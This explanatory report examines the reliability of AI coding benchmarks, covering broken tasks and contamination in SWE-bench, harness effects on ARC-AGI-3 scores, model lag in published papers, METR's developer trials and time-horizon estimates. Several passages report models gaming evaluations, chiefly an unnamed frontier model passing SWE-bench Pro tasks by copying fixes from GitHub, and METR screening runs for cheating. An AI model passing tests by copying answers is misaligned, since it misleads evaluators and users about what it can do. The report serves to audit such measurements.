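False acceptances matter about as much as false rejections. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, added stronger tests to half the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. About a fifth of the top 30 agents' passing solutions then failed, and the best score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, a loss of 83 tasks. The new tests may reject some correct solutions, but correcting the scores only for false rejections would make the agents look better than they are.

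### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, made by the data company Scale AI. Its tasks are larger, with human fixes averaging 107 lines across four files, and each comes with a written list of requirements. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the 731 public tasks were "contamination-resistant by design", because their code has licences that discourage companies from training on it. OpenAI still found some contamination when it tested for it, though less than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

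The recommendation lasted five months, until OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated in July 2026 that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. By then, the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter had picked out 286 suspicious tasks. After AI agents examined them, a researcher made the final decision and judged 200 to be broken (27.4% of the public tasks). In a separate review of the same tasks, with five engineers on each, the count was 249 (34.1%). The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the description asked for one space but the hidden test required two, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail.

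Some of the broken tasks have tests that are too weak, which makes them easier to pass. These were 4.1% of the benchmark by the first count and 9.4% by the engineers' count. The other broken tasks, 23% to 25% of the benchmark, could block a correct solution, so the highest possible score is 75% to 77%. It would be 70% if 30% of the tasks were impossible.

The best score is 80.3%, or 587 tasks, which is still 26 to 36 more than the number of tasks that weren't blocked. An agent that passed every unblocked task would have needed to pass only 15% to 20% of the blocked ones to get that score, which lucky guesses might explain. But real agents also fail some unblocked tasks, so the top-scoring agent must have passed a larger share of the blocked ones.

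Copying may explain many of these passes. Dan and colleagues report that one frontier model, which they do not name, had solved 351 tasks with fixes copied word for word from GitHub. After they blocked access to the site, only 237 of those tasks still passed. The other 114 are worth about 16 points on the whole benchmark. According to The Decoder, the firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its ranking of coding agents in June 2026 because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

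OpenAI had a commercial reason to welcome the end of SWE-bench Pro. In the Artificial Analysis ranking, its Codex agent with GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 points on that benchmark, against 64 to 84 on the other tests. But others with different interests found similar problems. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports an audit by Datacurve, which has its own coding benchmark. Scale AI has since revised SWE-bench Pro with Reflection AI.

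| Who checked SWE-bench Pro | Interest | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sells coding models | 27.4% to 34.1% of tasks broken |
| Aggarwal and Hu | University researchers | 35% of tasks have overly strict tests |
| Datacurve, as reported by VentureBeat | Makes a competing benchmark | Wrong verdict in about a third of the runs it reviewed |
| Dan and colleagues | Work for Scale AI, which made the benchmark, and Reflection AI | 66% of tasks repaired or removed |

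These percentages measure different things. Aggarwal and Hu had no SWE-bench Pro tasks known to be sound, so they could not measure their method's false alarm rate there. Scale AI's figure is high partly because just over half of the 480 affected tasks had problems with the grading software or the test environment. Still, the four checks together make it hard to blame the problems on OpenAI's interests alone.

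The revised benchmark has 642 tasks. To check a rewritten description, Scale AI gave it to an engineer who had not seen the original task or its fix, and kept it only if the engineer's solution passed the hidden tests. Claude Opus 5 then solved all but four of the tasks (99.4%). In a sample of 27 tasks with repaired descriptions, every agent setup had failed 18 before the repair, and all the frontier systems solved 15 afterwards. These results strongly suggest that bad descriptions had caused many of the earlier failures. They are weaker evidence of the models' skill, because the original fixes were public before the companies trained these models, and the researchers acknowledge that their safeguards cannot prevent memorization.

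### Tasks newer than the model

A model cannot have memorized a fix that a programmer wrote after its training ended. *SWE-rebench* (2025) describes a system that keeps collecting new software problems from GitHub for this reason. The cloud company Nebius uses these tasks in its *SWE-rebench* leaderboard. Nebius says it tests all models with the same harness and uses their release dates to track possible contamination.

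Scores on these tasks can be much lower than on the older ones. Papernotes' *SWE-rebench*, a summary of the research, reports that the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 solved 39.7% of tasks on SWE-bench but only 21.3% on SWE-rebench. The newer tasks come from other projects and may be harder, so the 18-point gap does not measure contamination alone.

Two versions of the model both scored about 21% on SWE-rebench, but on SWE-bench the earlier version scored 35% and the later one 40%. An update that made the model a better programmer should have raised both scores, so the later version may have been trained on more of the SWE-bench answers.

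LiveCodeBench collects problems from the same contest sites over time, so scores on older and newer problems can be compared within one benchmark. *Towards Comprehensive Benchmarking Infrastructure for LLMs In Software Engineering* (2026) reports that scores drop by 15% to 20% on problems published after a model's training data ends. This drop is easier to attribute to contamination than a difference between two benchmarks, although newer contest problems could also be harder.

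Fresh tasks are less useful for measuring progress over time, because scores can rise even when the models stay the same. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 51.7% of 48 tasks in the January 2026 edition and 65.3% of 57 tasks in the February edition, while the open model GLM-5 rose from 42.1% to 62.8%. Neither model had changed. With 57 tasks, chance in the choice of tasks can move a score by about 12 points in either direction. AI Productivity notes that the organisers had also removed an 80-step limit and changed the prompts for the February edition.

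New tasks can also have overly strict tests, because the tests still come from the original projects. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) checked 2,265 tasks in SWE-Gym, a collection that developers use for training agents. For 1,091 of them, AI auditors found that the tests rejected a working alternative solution, and auditors from two model families agreed on 963.

### Newly written tasks and private code

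OpenAI now recommends that experienced developers write benchmark tasks specifically for testing models. The answers to such tasks are not on the internet beforehand, and the writers can design tests that accept any correct solution. But the tasks in Terminal-Bench were written for the benchmark, and its maintainers still found problems in about a third of them, according to *Benchmarks as Software* (2026). They released a repaired version, 2.1, and recommend checking and repairing benchmarks continuously, as programmers do with software. Scores should then be reported with the benchmark's version number, since the same agent may score differently after a repair.

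A change of benchmark can also change which product looks best. Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE, Datacurve's benchmark of 113 tasks from 91 projects. The Decoder reports that the switch raised Codex with GPT-5.5 from 65 to 76 points in the overall ranking, ahead of Claude Code with Opus 4.8 at 73. Datacurve says its own benchmark reflects what developers experience in their daily work, but the new ranking does not confirm this.

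Models are less likely to have seen private company code, and Scale AI built 276 of its tasks from the code of 18 startups. GPT-5's score fell from 23.1% on the public tasks to 14.9% on the private ones, and Claude Opus 4.1's fell from 22.7% to 17.8%. GPT-5's drop is statistically significant, but Opus 4.1's is not. Scale AI concludes that private code gives a more realistic measure of how well models handle unfamiliar projects. However, the private tasks may also be harder, and the comparison cannot show whether scores fell for that reason or because the models had already seen the public code.

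A newer benchmark of this kind gives far lower scores than the repaired SWE-bench Pro. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tested agents on code the company had licensed from other businesses. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 38.8% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 33.8%, while they solved 99.1% and 96.9% of the repaired SWE-bench Pro tasks, respectively.

This does not show that 60 points of the public score came from memory. Real-SWE has only ten tasks, which the company ran eight times with each agent, so one task is worth ten points. The company also deliberately leaves its instructions slightly incomplete and expects agents to infer the rest from the code and surrounding tools. If some of the missing requirements are impossible to infer, the resulting failures are false rejections. Keeping a benchmark private protects it from contamination but also stops outsiders from checking whether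 the tests are fair.

### Audit trails

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Leaderboard organisers would publish how they reviewed the tasks, what they removed, which unstated requirements the tests contain, how they checked for leaks and how uncertain the results are. They would also report a separate score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest. Ganhotra wants companies to follow the same rule for their internal benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, for example, it reported 73.1% on a private test called Expert-SWE without disclosing what the test contains or how anyone had vetted it.

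Companies already disclose some of the problems. In their launch announcements, OpenAI put a note about evidence of memorization next to GPT-5.5's SWE-bench Pro score, and Anthropic included a similar footnote for Claude Opus 4.7. But buyers can't work out from a general warning how many points to subtract.

Nobody has tested whether audit trails lead to better decisions, but Aggarwal and Hu's study shows how they help researchers. Aggarwal and Hu could measure their method's accuracy without hiring reviewers because task-by-task ratings from OpenAI's 2024 screening were available, and they could also rerun 2,186 failed solutions because the leaderboard had kept them.

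Ganhotra points out that OpenAI did not publish its task-by-task judgements from either of its 2026 audits. Anyone with the list of the 82 flawed tasks and a record of which tasks Claude Opus 5 passed could calculate the model's score on the other 418.

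## Test settings and publication delay

A finding from a benchmark with sound tests and secret answers can still be out of date on the day it is published. Sometimes a better model came out while the researchers were writing up the results or waiting for reviewers. Sometimes they tested a cheaper version of the best model, such as GPT-4o mini when GPT-4o was available. And sometimes their settings limited the model, for example by giving it no tools. If the paper does not report the settings, a reader cannot tell whether the task was beyond the model or the test was set up badly.

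These causes can combine. Iacono lists a paper on PROBE, a framework for testing code generation, that appeared on 15 July 2026. The newest model it named, GPT-4.1-mini, was 457 days old and a smaller version of GPT-4.1. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 six days before the paper appeared. It is fair to conclude that AI in July 2026 could solve any task GPT-4.1-mini solved, but the model's failures are very little evidence of what the best models could not do by then.

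### How settings changed the scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small two-dimensional games from the ARC Prize Foundation. An agent gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all the games. The score compares the agent's actions with a human baseline, so it depends on efficiency as well as winning.

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best models could barely play its games. The April revision of the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), gives a best score of 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%, while GPT-5.5 had only 0.4%.

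This puzzled OpenAI's researchers, because GPT-5.6 Sol had finished much longer video games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the trouble to the official harness. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages, which recorded the early moves.

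OpenAI changed both settings to match its own products. The model now kept its reasoning, and a summary replaced the older part of a long conversation (OpenAI calls this compaction). On the public games, the same model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. In one game, it solved all six levels, although no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

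OpenAI wants its models to look good, and it ran this test itself. But in September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra both ways on its Semi-Private set, which is separate from the public games. Its Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the context management that the model's own company designed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and costs, among others (costs rounded to the nearest $100):

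| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The two best-known scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the highest for each harness and were obtained at different levels of reasoning effort. At the same effort setting, the two harnesses' scores differed by 36 points at "max" and 81 points at "low". TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with no reasoning effort in OpenAI's adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. The higher scores also cost less to produce.

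Which scores to compare depends on the claim:

| Comparison | What differs | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 in March (0.50%) and Astra in September (62.7%), common harness | Model | The best models improved greatly in six months |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (7.8%) and Astra (62.7%), common harness | Model | Astra is much better at these games than Sol |
| Astra with the common harness (62.7%) and with the adapter (99.9%) | Harness and reasoning effort | The common harness held Astra back |
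| Sol with the common harness (7.8%) and Astra with the adapter (99.9%) | Model, harness and possibly effort | No claim about the model alone |

The March comparison depends on ARC Prize not having materially changed its common harness in the meantime. The comparison that spread was 7.8% with 99.9%. TNW admits that its launch coverage used it without mentioning the harnesses. About 55 points of that 92-point gap remain when both models use the common harness.

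OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had "saturated" ARC-AGI-3 at 99.9%. On launch day, Buntz (2026) reported both that score and a score of 62.7%, and explained the difference, in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now reports results from both harnesses.

OpenAI recommends its own settings for comparing models because they match how people use its products. ARC Prize prefers a common interface for comparing companies, and believes a future general AI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. Each choice suits its purpose. A buyer needs the score from the settings the product will use, but anyone who claims that AI cannot do something has to try the best settings available. The very low scores of early 2026 came from a harness that made learning over time unnecessarily hard.

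For coding, Gringras and Salahshoor built an example from published scores on SWE-bench Verified. They start with Claude Opus 4.6 at 80.8% and apply nine downgrades, including a weaker model, less reasoning, a simpler harness and no tools. The estimated score falls to 9.9%. This is not a measurement, because only three of the nine steps rest on direct comparisons on this benchmark, and those also involve a change of model. Small losses can still compound into a large one. If each of nine independent downgrades preserves 90% of the performance, only 39% remains.

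### An audit of 18,574 evaluations

*Frontier Lag* estimates how far models in research papers lag behind the best ones. Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, a database of research publications, for papers on language models from January 2022 to April 2026. A language model read the titles and abstracts of 112,303 results and selected 18,574 papers that tested at least one named model on an applied task. Many were about medicine, and only a small share were about coding.

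The researchers represented each paper by the strongest model it tested. They then used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to calculate:

gap = ECI of the best model available on the test date − ECI of the paper's strongest model

The researchers could do this for 12,668 papers. The median gap was 10.45 points, and 2,174 papers had no gap. For scale, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart, and the researchers put the average step between major generations at about 12 points. The gap grew by about 4 points a year.

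By the researchers' count, the strongest model in 995 papers from 2025 and 2026 was GPT-3.5 or earlier. Only 207 of these papers said so explicitly. Most of the others just said "ChatGPT", which the researchers treated as a 2023 version of GPT-3.5. When they instead chose the likely version based on the paper's date, the median gap for the whole set fell to 9.01 points.

They separately measured the effect of testing a cheaper model instead of a stronger one from the same family, using 4,014 papers where the stronger model was already available and had come out within 90 days of the one tested. The median difference was 12.63 points, but this figure is sensitive to a single release date. In 2,588 of the papers, the pair was GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, whose dates in the data are exactly 90 days apart. Moving GPT-4's date back by one day, to the release date OpenAI gives, lowers the median to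 8.54 points.

The researchers could only count which settings the papers disclosed. Of the full texts on models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% reported whether it was on. Of those on models that can use tools, 5.6% reported whether the model had access to any. Only 36 of 3,052 papers reported every setting that applied. It is therefore impossible to tell how many points poor settings took off scores across the literature, though ARC-AGI-3 shows that the loss can be large.

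### What the assumed test dates do to the gap

To know which model was the best at the time of a test, one needs the date of the test. Only 18.4% of the full texts gave it. For the other papers, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. They also tried other delays:

| Test date used | Median gap in ECI points |
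|---|---|
| Day of publication | 14.84 |
| 180 days before publication | 10.45 |
| 365 days before publication | 3.83 |
| Date stated in the paper (746 papers only) | 3.52 |

The gap is positive in every case, so the typical paper tested something weaker than the best model of the time, but the size of the gap is much less certain. If the papers with stated dates are typical, the headline figure is about three times too high. They may not be typical, because 28% of medical papers stated a date and only 5% of coding papers did. Using stated dates gives similar results to assuming a delay of 365 days. This may be because researchers usually test about a year before publication, but differences between fields could also explain it.

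A reader who opens a paper on the day it appears can ask a simpler question about how far the tested model is behind the current best one, regardless of the test date. The publication-day figure of 14.84 points nearly answers this, since the calculation used an earlier date only for the few papers that stated one. By this measure, the model tested in a typical paper is more than a major generation behind when the paper comes out. Slow publication may account for much of that gap, and the researchers' choice of model for less of it than the 10.45 figure suggests. Gringras and Salahshoor do not try to separate the two.

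The audit also warns that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". It did not rerun any of the experiments, so nobody knows how many of the conclusions would change with a better model. It found no clear difference in strength between the models tested in papers with negative conclusions and those tested in papers with positive ones (−0.29 points, 95% confidence interval −0.79 to 0.20). The audit therefore gives no reason to think that papers reached negative conclusions because their models were old.

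Testing an old model still weakens negative conclusions more than positive ones, because a newer model may succeed where the old one failed. Abstracts often make this worse by drawing conclusions about "AI" as a class. About half do so, and the odds of it rose by 23% with each year of publication.

### Which conclusions age fastest

Iacono's audit covers 40 studies that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026. The median model age was 281 days across all the studies, 395 days for the 25 journal articles, and 56 days for the 14 preprints. In 35 of the studies, at least one of the tested model families already had a successor when the study appeared. The sample was not random, and Iacono coded it alone, so these numbers do not give a rate for the whole field.

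Preprints were faster, but a recent preprint can still test old models. In three that appeared on 15 July 2026, the newest models tested were between 455 and 722 days old. Even quick studies can miss the newest model. BackendForge, a benchmark for agents that write server software, came out four days after GPT-5.6, but the strongest model it tested was GPT-5.5, which was then 80 days old.

Only three of the 40 studies clearly reran tests with a newer model. One was DevBench, a coding benchmark whose third version included a model 22 days old. The benchmark also changed between versions, so a difference in scores would not be due to the models alone.

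How much an old model matters depends on the conclusion. Iacono sorts conclusions into four types, to which the following table adds hypothetical examples from coding:

| Type of conclusion | Example | How fast it is likely to age | What to do about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current capability or ranking | Agent A fixes more bugs than agent B | Fast, after a major release or a change of harness | Date the claim, list newer models and retest if the result could change |
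| Behaviour of a product | The agent refuses certain security tasks | Fast, when the company changes the product or its rules | Report the full setup and say which changes would call for a new test |
| Error patterns and their causes | The agent overlooks requirements in other files | Varies, since a pattern can persist while scores rise | Retest typical failures |
| Effects on people and institutions | Reviewers check an agent's code less carefully | Often more slowly | Record the model and ask whether the effect depends on its abilities |

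The ordering is plausible, but at least one well-known finding about people lost its currency quickly.

### METR's trials with experienced developers

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomized trial to find out whether AI tools made programmers faster. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes 16 developers who completed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average. The developers had worked on these large projects for an average of five years. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with an AI agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

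The researchers calculated the effect on working time as:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

After adjusting for how difficult the developers had expected each task to be, tasks took 19% longer with AI than without it (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Before the trial, the developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

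The researchers warned against reducing this result to "AI slows programmers down". They said that future models might well speed up developers in the same setting, and that small new projects might already benefit. The developers mostly used frontier models, so old models don't explain the slowdown, but settings could have contributed. The later version of *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) lists poor elicitation among the factors with an unclear effect, because the developers generated few tokens and did not try some ways of making the AI more reliable.

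METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that using AI changed task time by −18% (interval −38% to +9%) for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, and by −4% (interval −15% to +9%) for the 47 new developers. Both intervals include zero, so neither group shows a clear gain on its own.

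METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks in the no-AI group. The missing tasks are probably the ones where AI would have helped most, so METR thinks AI saved more time than the results show. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged people from joining. Developers who worked on something else while an agent was running also found it hard to say how long each task had taken them.

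A rough calculation from the two intervals suggests that the returning developers' change from 19% slower to 18% faster is larger than chance would usually produce. But only ten of the original 16 came back, and the pay and choice of tasks had changed along with the tools. METR's two accounts of the trial also differ in tone. In a short progress report, METR (2026) says the new data suggest "material acceleration", but in the detailed article it calls them "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

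The 2025 measurement is still valid for the developers and tools in that trial. Within about a year, however, the evidence no longer supported the claim that current AI tools slow experienced developers down. The follow-up does not establish how much faster they have become.

Surveying developers is cheaper than running a trial, but the answers are hard to trust. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. The median reported gain in the value of their work was smaller, at 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the first trial. Respondents also recalled a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, when that trial was under way and its developers were slower with AI. The survey respondents were different people doing different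 work, but their memories may be too optimistic in the same way.

### Reporting rules and their cost

Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist for papers that test language models. Its items include the exact model version, test date, reasoning mode, tools, harness, prompts and sampling settings. They want journals and reviewers to enforce the checklist, and funders to require it and provide access to the models. Researchers know most of this information when they run a test, so recording it should take little effort, but a paper that reports all of it can still describe an old model.

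Iacono's six practices also cover what happens after the test:

1. Say whether the conclusion is a dated observation, a claim about current capability, a description of a product or a longer-lasting finding about people.
2. Publish the exact model, dates and settings.
3. When a journal accepts the paper, add a note on newer models and the conclusions they might affect.
4. If an important conclusion is likely to change, choose a small set of cases in advance and rerun them on a newer model.
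5. Keep the original analysis and publish any rerun as a dated addition, whatever the result.
6. Decide what will trigger the next review, and state results with their model, date and settings.

Most of this needs only good records and a few extra paragraphs, but reruns are expensive. In ARC Prize's tests, testing a single configuration of GPT-6 Astra cost between about $17,000 and $50,000. METR's first trial took about 490 hours of developers' time, or roughly $74,000 at $150 an hour, excluding analysis. Iacono agrees that repeating everything after each release would be too costly and often unnecessary, and therefore recommends the small set of cases. Nobody has yet tested whether such a set reliably predicts the result of a full rerun.

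Waiting can also make a tool's effect harder to measure. By the time METR repeated its trial, so many developers depended on AI that METR could no longer fairly compare work done with and without it. Researchers studying how a tool changes people's work may have to measure work without the tool while people are still willing to do it that way.

Voluntary reporting also tends to omit important settings. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an audit of 159 medical papers in leading journals, in which 96.9% gave the model version, about half gave the query date and only 6.3% said whether the model had web access. A journal that does not want to impose a whole checklist could start by requiring the test date, which takes one line to report. Missing test dates are the main reason the median gap in *Frontier Lag* could be anywhere from about 4 to 15 points.

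## Task length as the boundary of what coding agents can do

METR's time horizons measure very different models on one scale, the human working time of the tasks they complete with 50% or 80% success. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that GPT-2 could complete tasks that take a programmer about two seconds, and GPT-5 tasks that take about three hours. An ordinary benchmark could not have compared the two, because GPT-2 would have failed every task hard enough to challenge GPT-5.

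Task length in hours measures a task's difficulty rather than the agent's working time. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR would count 1,000 one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because many people or agents could divide up the problems. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

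### How METR calculates a time horizon

In January 2026, METR published Time Horizon 1.1, a set of 228 tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds and the longest about 30 hours. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run faster without breaking any of its functions. A scoring program marks each result.

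The calculation has four steps:

1. METR pays skilled people to attempt each task, usually about four times in all, and times them. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the length is two hours. For 29% of the tasks METR has no valid times and uses an expert's value.
2. The agent attempts each task six times, within a limit on time and on the amount of text it can produce. METR records each run as a success or a failure, and human reviewers check runs that look like cheating.
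3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. It finds the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

The curve in the third step is a logistic curve. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as:

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = α − β · log₂(t)

Here t is the human time and p is the agent's chance of success. The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of success, which are 1 (even odds) when p is 50% and 4 when p is 80%. Each time the task length doubles, log₂(t) goes up by 1 and the logarithm of the odds goes down by β. A model with a high β does well up to a certain length and then falls off sharply, while a low β means that its success declines slowly. METR fits α and β separately for each model. Setting the odds to 1 and to 4 gives the two horizons:

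H₅₀ = 2^(α/β)

H₈₀ = H₅₀ / 2^(ln 4 / β)

### A worked example

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists values from METR's data file as it stood on 6 October 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. These two values determine its whole curve of success rate against task length.

Twelve hours is 10.3 times as long as 70 minutes, or 3.36 doublings. Over those doublings the odds of success fall from 4 (an 80% chance) to 1 (a 50% chance), so β is ln 4 / 3.36, or 0.41, and each doubling multiplies the odds by about 0.66. A 40-hour task is 1.74 doublings longer than a 12-hour one. The odds of success at 40 hours are therefore 0.66^1.74, or 0.49, and the chance of success is 0.49 / 1.49, about 33%.

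| Task length | 18 min | 70 min | 3 hours | 6 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours | 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted success, Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 33% |

The success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, with no sharp drop at 12 hours. An agent with a 12-hour horizon fails three in ten three-hour tasks and would complete a third of week-long (40-hour) tasks, though the second figure is an extrapolation because METR has no 40-hour tasks in this suite. The curve is also uncertain for very short tasks. It crosses 99% success at about 19 seconds, but METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

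The curve is inconsistent with a constant risk of failure per hour. It gives an 81% chance of success on a one-hour task. If every hour of work carried the same independent risk, the chance of completing a 12-hour task would be 0.81^12, or about 8%, but the curve gives 50%. One possible reason is that agents notice and repair some of their own mistakes. Another is that each agent can do certain tasks and can't do others, whatever their length, and that the tasks it can't do are more common among long ones.

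Repeated runs support the second explanation. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if runs were independent and the fitted curve were right, an agent that attempts a task several times would get the same result on every run in about 60% of cases. In METR's data, this happened in 83% of cases. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), which reanalyses more than 65,000 of METR's runs, argues that repeated runs of the same task can show how the risk of failure changes during the task, while the time-horizon curve cannot.

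### How long until an agent can do a longer task

METR has found that the time horizon of the best models grows roughly exponentially, so it has a doubling time. If the horizon is H now and doubles every d months, it will be H · 2^(t/d) after t months. Setting this equal to a longer task length L and solving for t gives the wait:

t = d · log₂(L / H)

Going from 12 to 40 hours takes 1.74 doublings, or about 6 months with a doubling time of 3.6 months and about 12 months with a doubling time of 7. Starting from the release of Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the best models would complete half of all 40-hour tasks by August 2026 at the faster rate or by February 2027 at the slower one.

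The wait is much longer for someone who needs 80% success. METR says the 50% and 80% trends are very similar, so the same doubling times should apply, but the 80% horizon starts at 70 minutes. Reaching 40 hours would take 5.1 doublings, or about 18 months at the faster rate and three years at the slower one. Even for 12-hour tasks, which Opus 4.6 completes half the time, reaching 80% success would take another year at a doubling time of 3.6 months.

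Published doubling times differ a good deal:

| Source of the estimate | Models covered | Doubling time (95% interval) | Wait from 12 to 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2025 | 2019 to 2025 | About 7 months | 12 months |
| METR, January 2026, old tasks | Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 9.4 months |
| METR, January 2026, new tasks | Since 2023 | 131 days (107–161) | 7.5 months |
| METR, January 2026, old tasks | Since 2024 | 109 days | 6.2 months |
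| METR, January 2026, new tasks | Since 2024 | 89 days | 5.1 months |
| METR's data file, October 2026, as given by Metavert | Since 2023 | 129 days (104–158) | 7.4 months |

The January rows show that a trend can change even when the models stay the same. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. It reports that these changes lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes. The trend line became steeper because estimates fell for earlier models and rose for later ones. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty and so measure a slightly different trend.

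The starting year matters even more. On the new tasks, moving it from 2023 to 2024 shortens the doubling time by about a third. Progress may have sped up, but a trend over a shorter period is also fitted to fewer models, and the newest models have the least certain time horizons.

### The update of November 2026

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite. METR also added more open-ended tasks, some of which require judgement, and the models did worse on these open-ended tasks.

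Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports, citing The Information, that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of these tasks doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, well within the range of METR's earlier estimates, so it would mean the trend since 2024 has more or less continued. These main figures come second-hand from the press, so they deserve less weight than the ones METR published itself in January.

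A work week is about 40 hours, and Astra came out in September 2026, close to the August date that the formula gives for a doubling time of 3.6 months. This is weak support for the formula because the press figure is rounded, the longer tasks are new, and the 3.6 months presumably comes from a fit that already includes Astra.

### Too few long tasks

To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that. This requirement became difficult to meet in early 2026. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those, so the other 26 lengths are estimates. According to Metavert, only five tasks in the suite take 16 hours or longer. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks, and it called the suite "nearly saturated" in its February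 2026 progress report.

A time horizon has no ceiling, so saturation shows up as wide confidence intervals, as in these values from METR's October data file:

| Model and release | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 min (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 min (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 min (27–170) |
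| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 min (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 min (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early), April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

The interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. That is a range of 3.5 doublings, or more than a year of progress at 3.6 months per doubling. If the true horizon is 5.3 hours, models would reach a 40-hour horizon 10.5 months after Opus 4.6's release at that rate. If it is 60.6 hours, Opus 4.6 could already complete more than half of 40-hour tasks when it came out.

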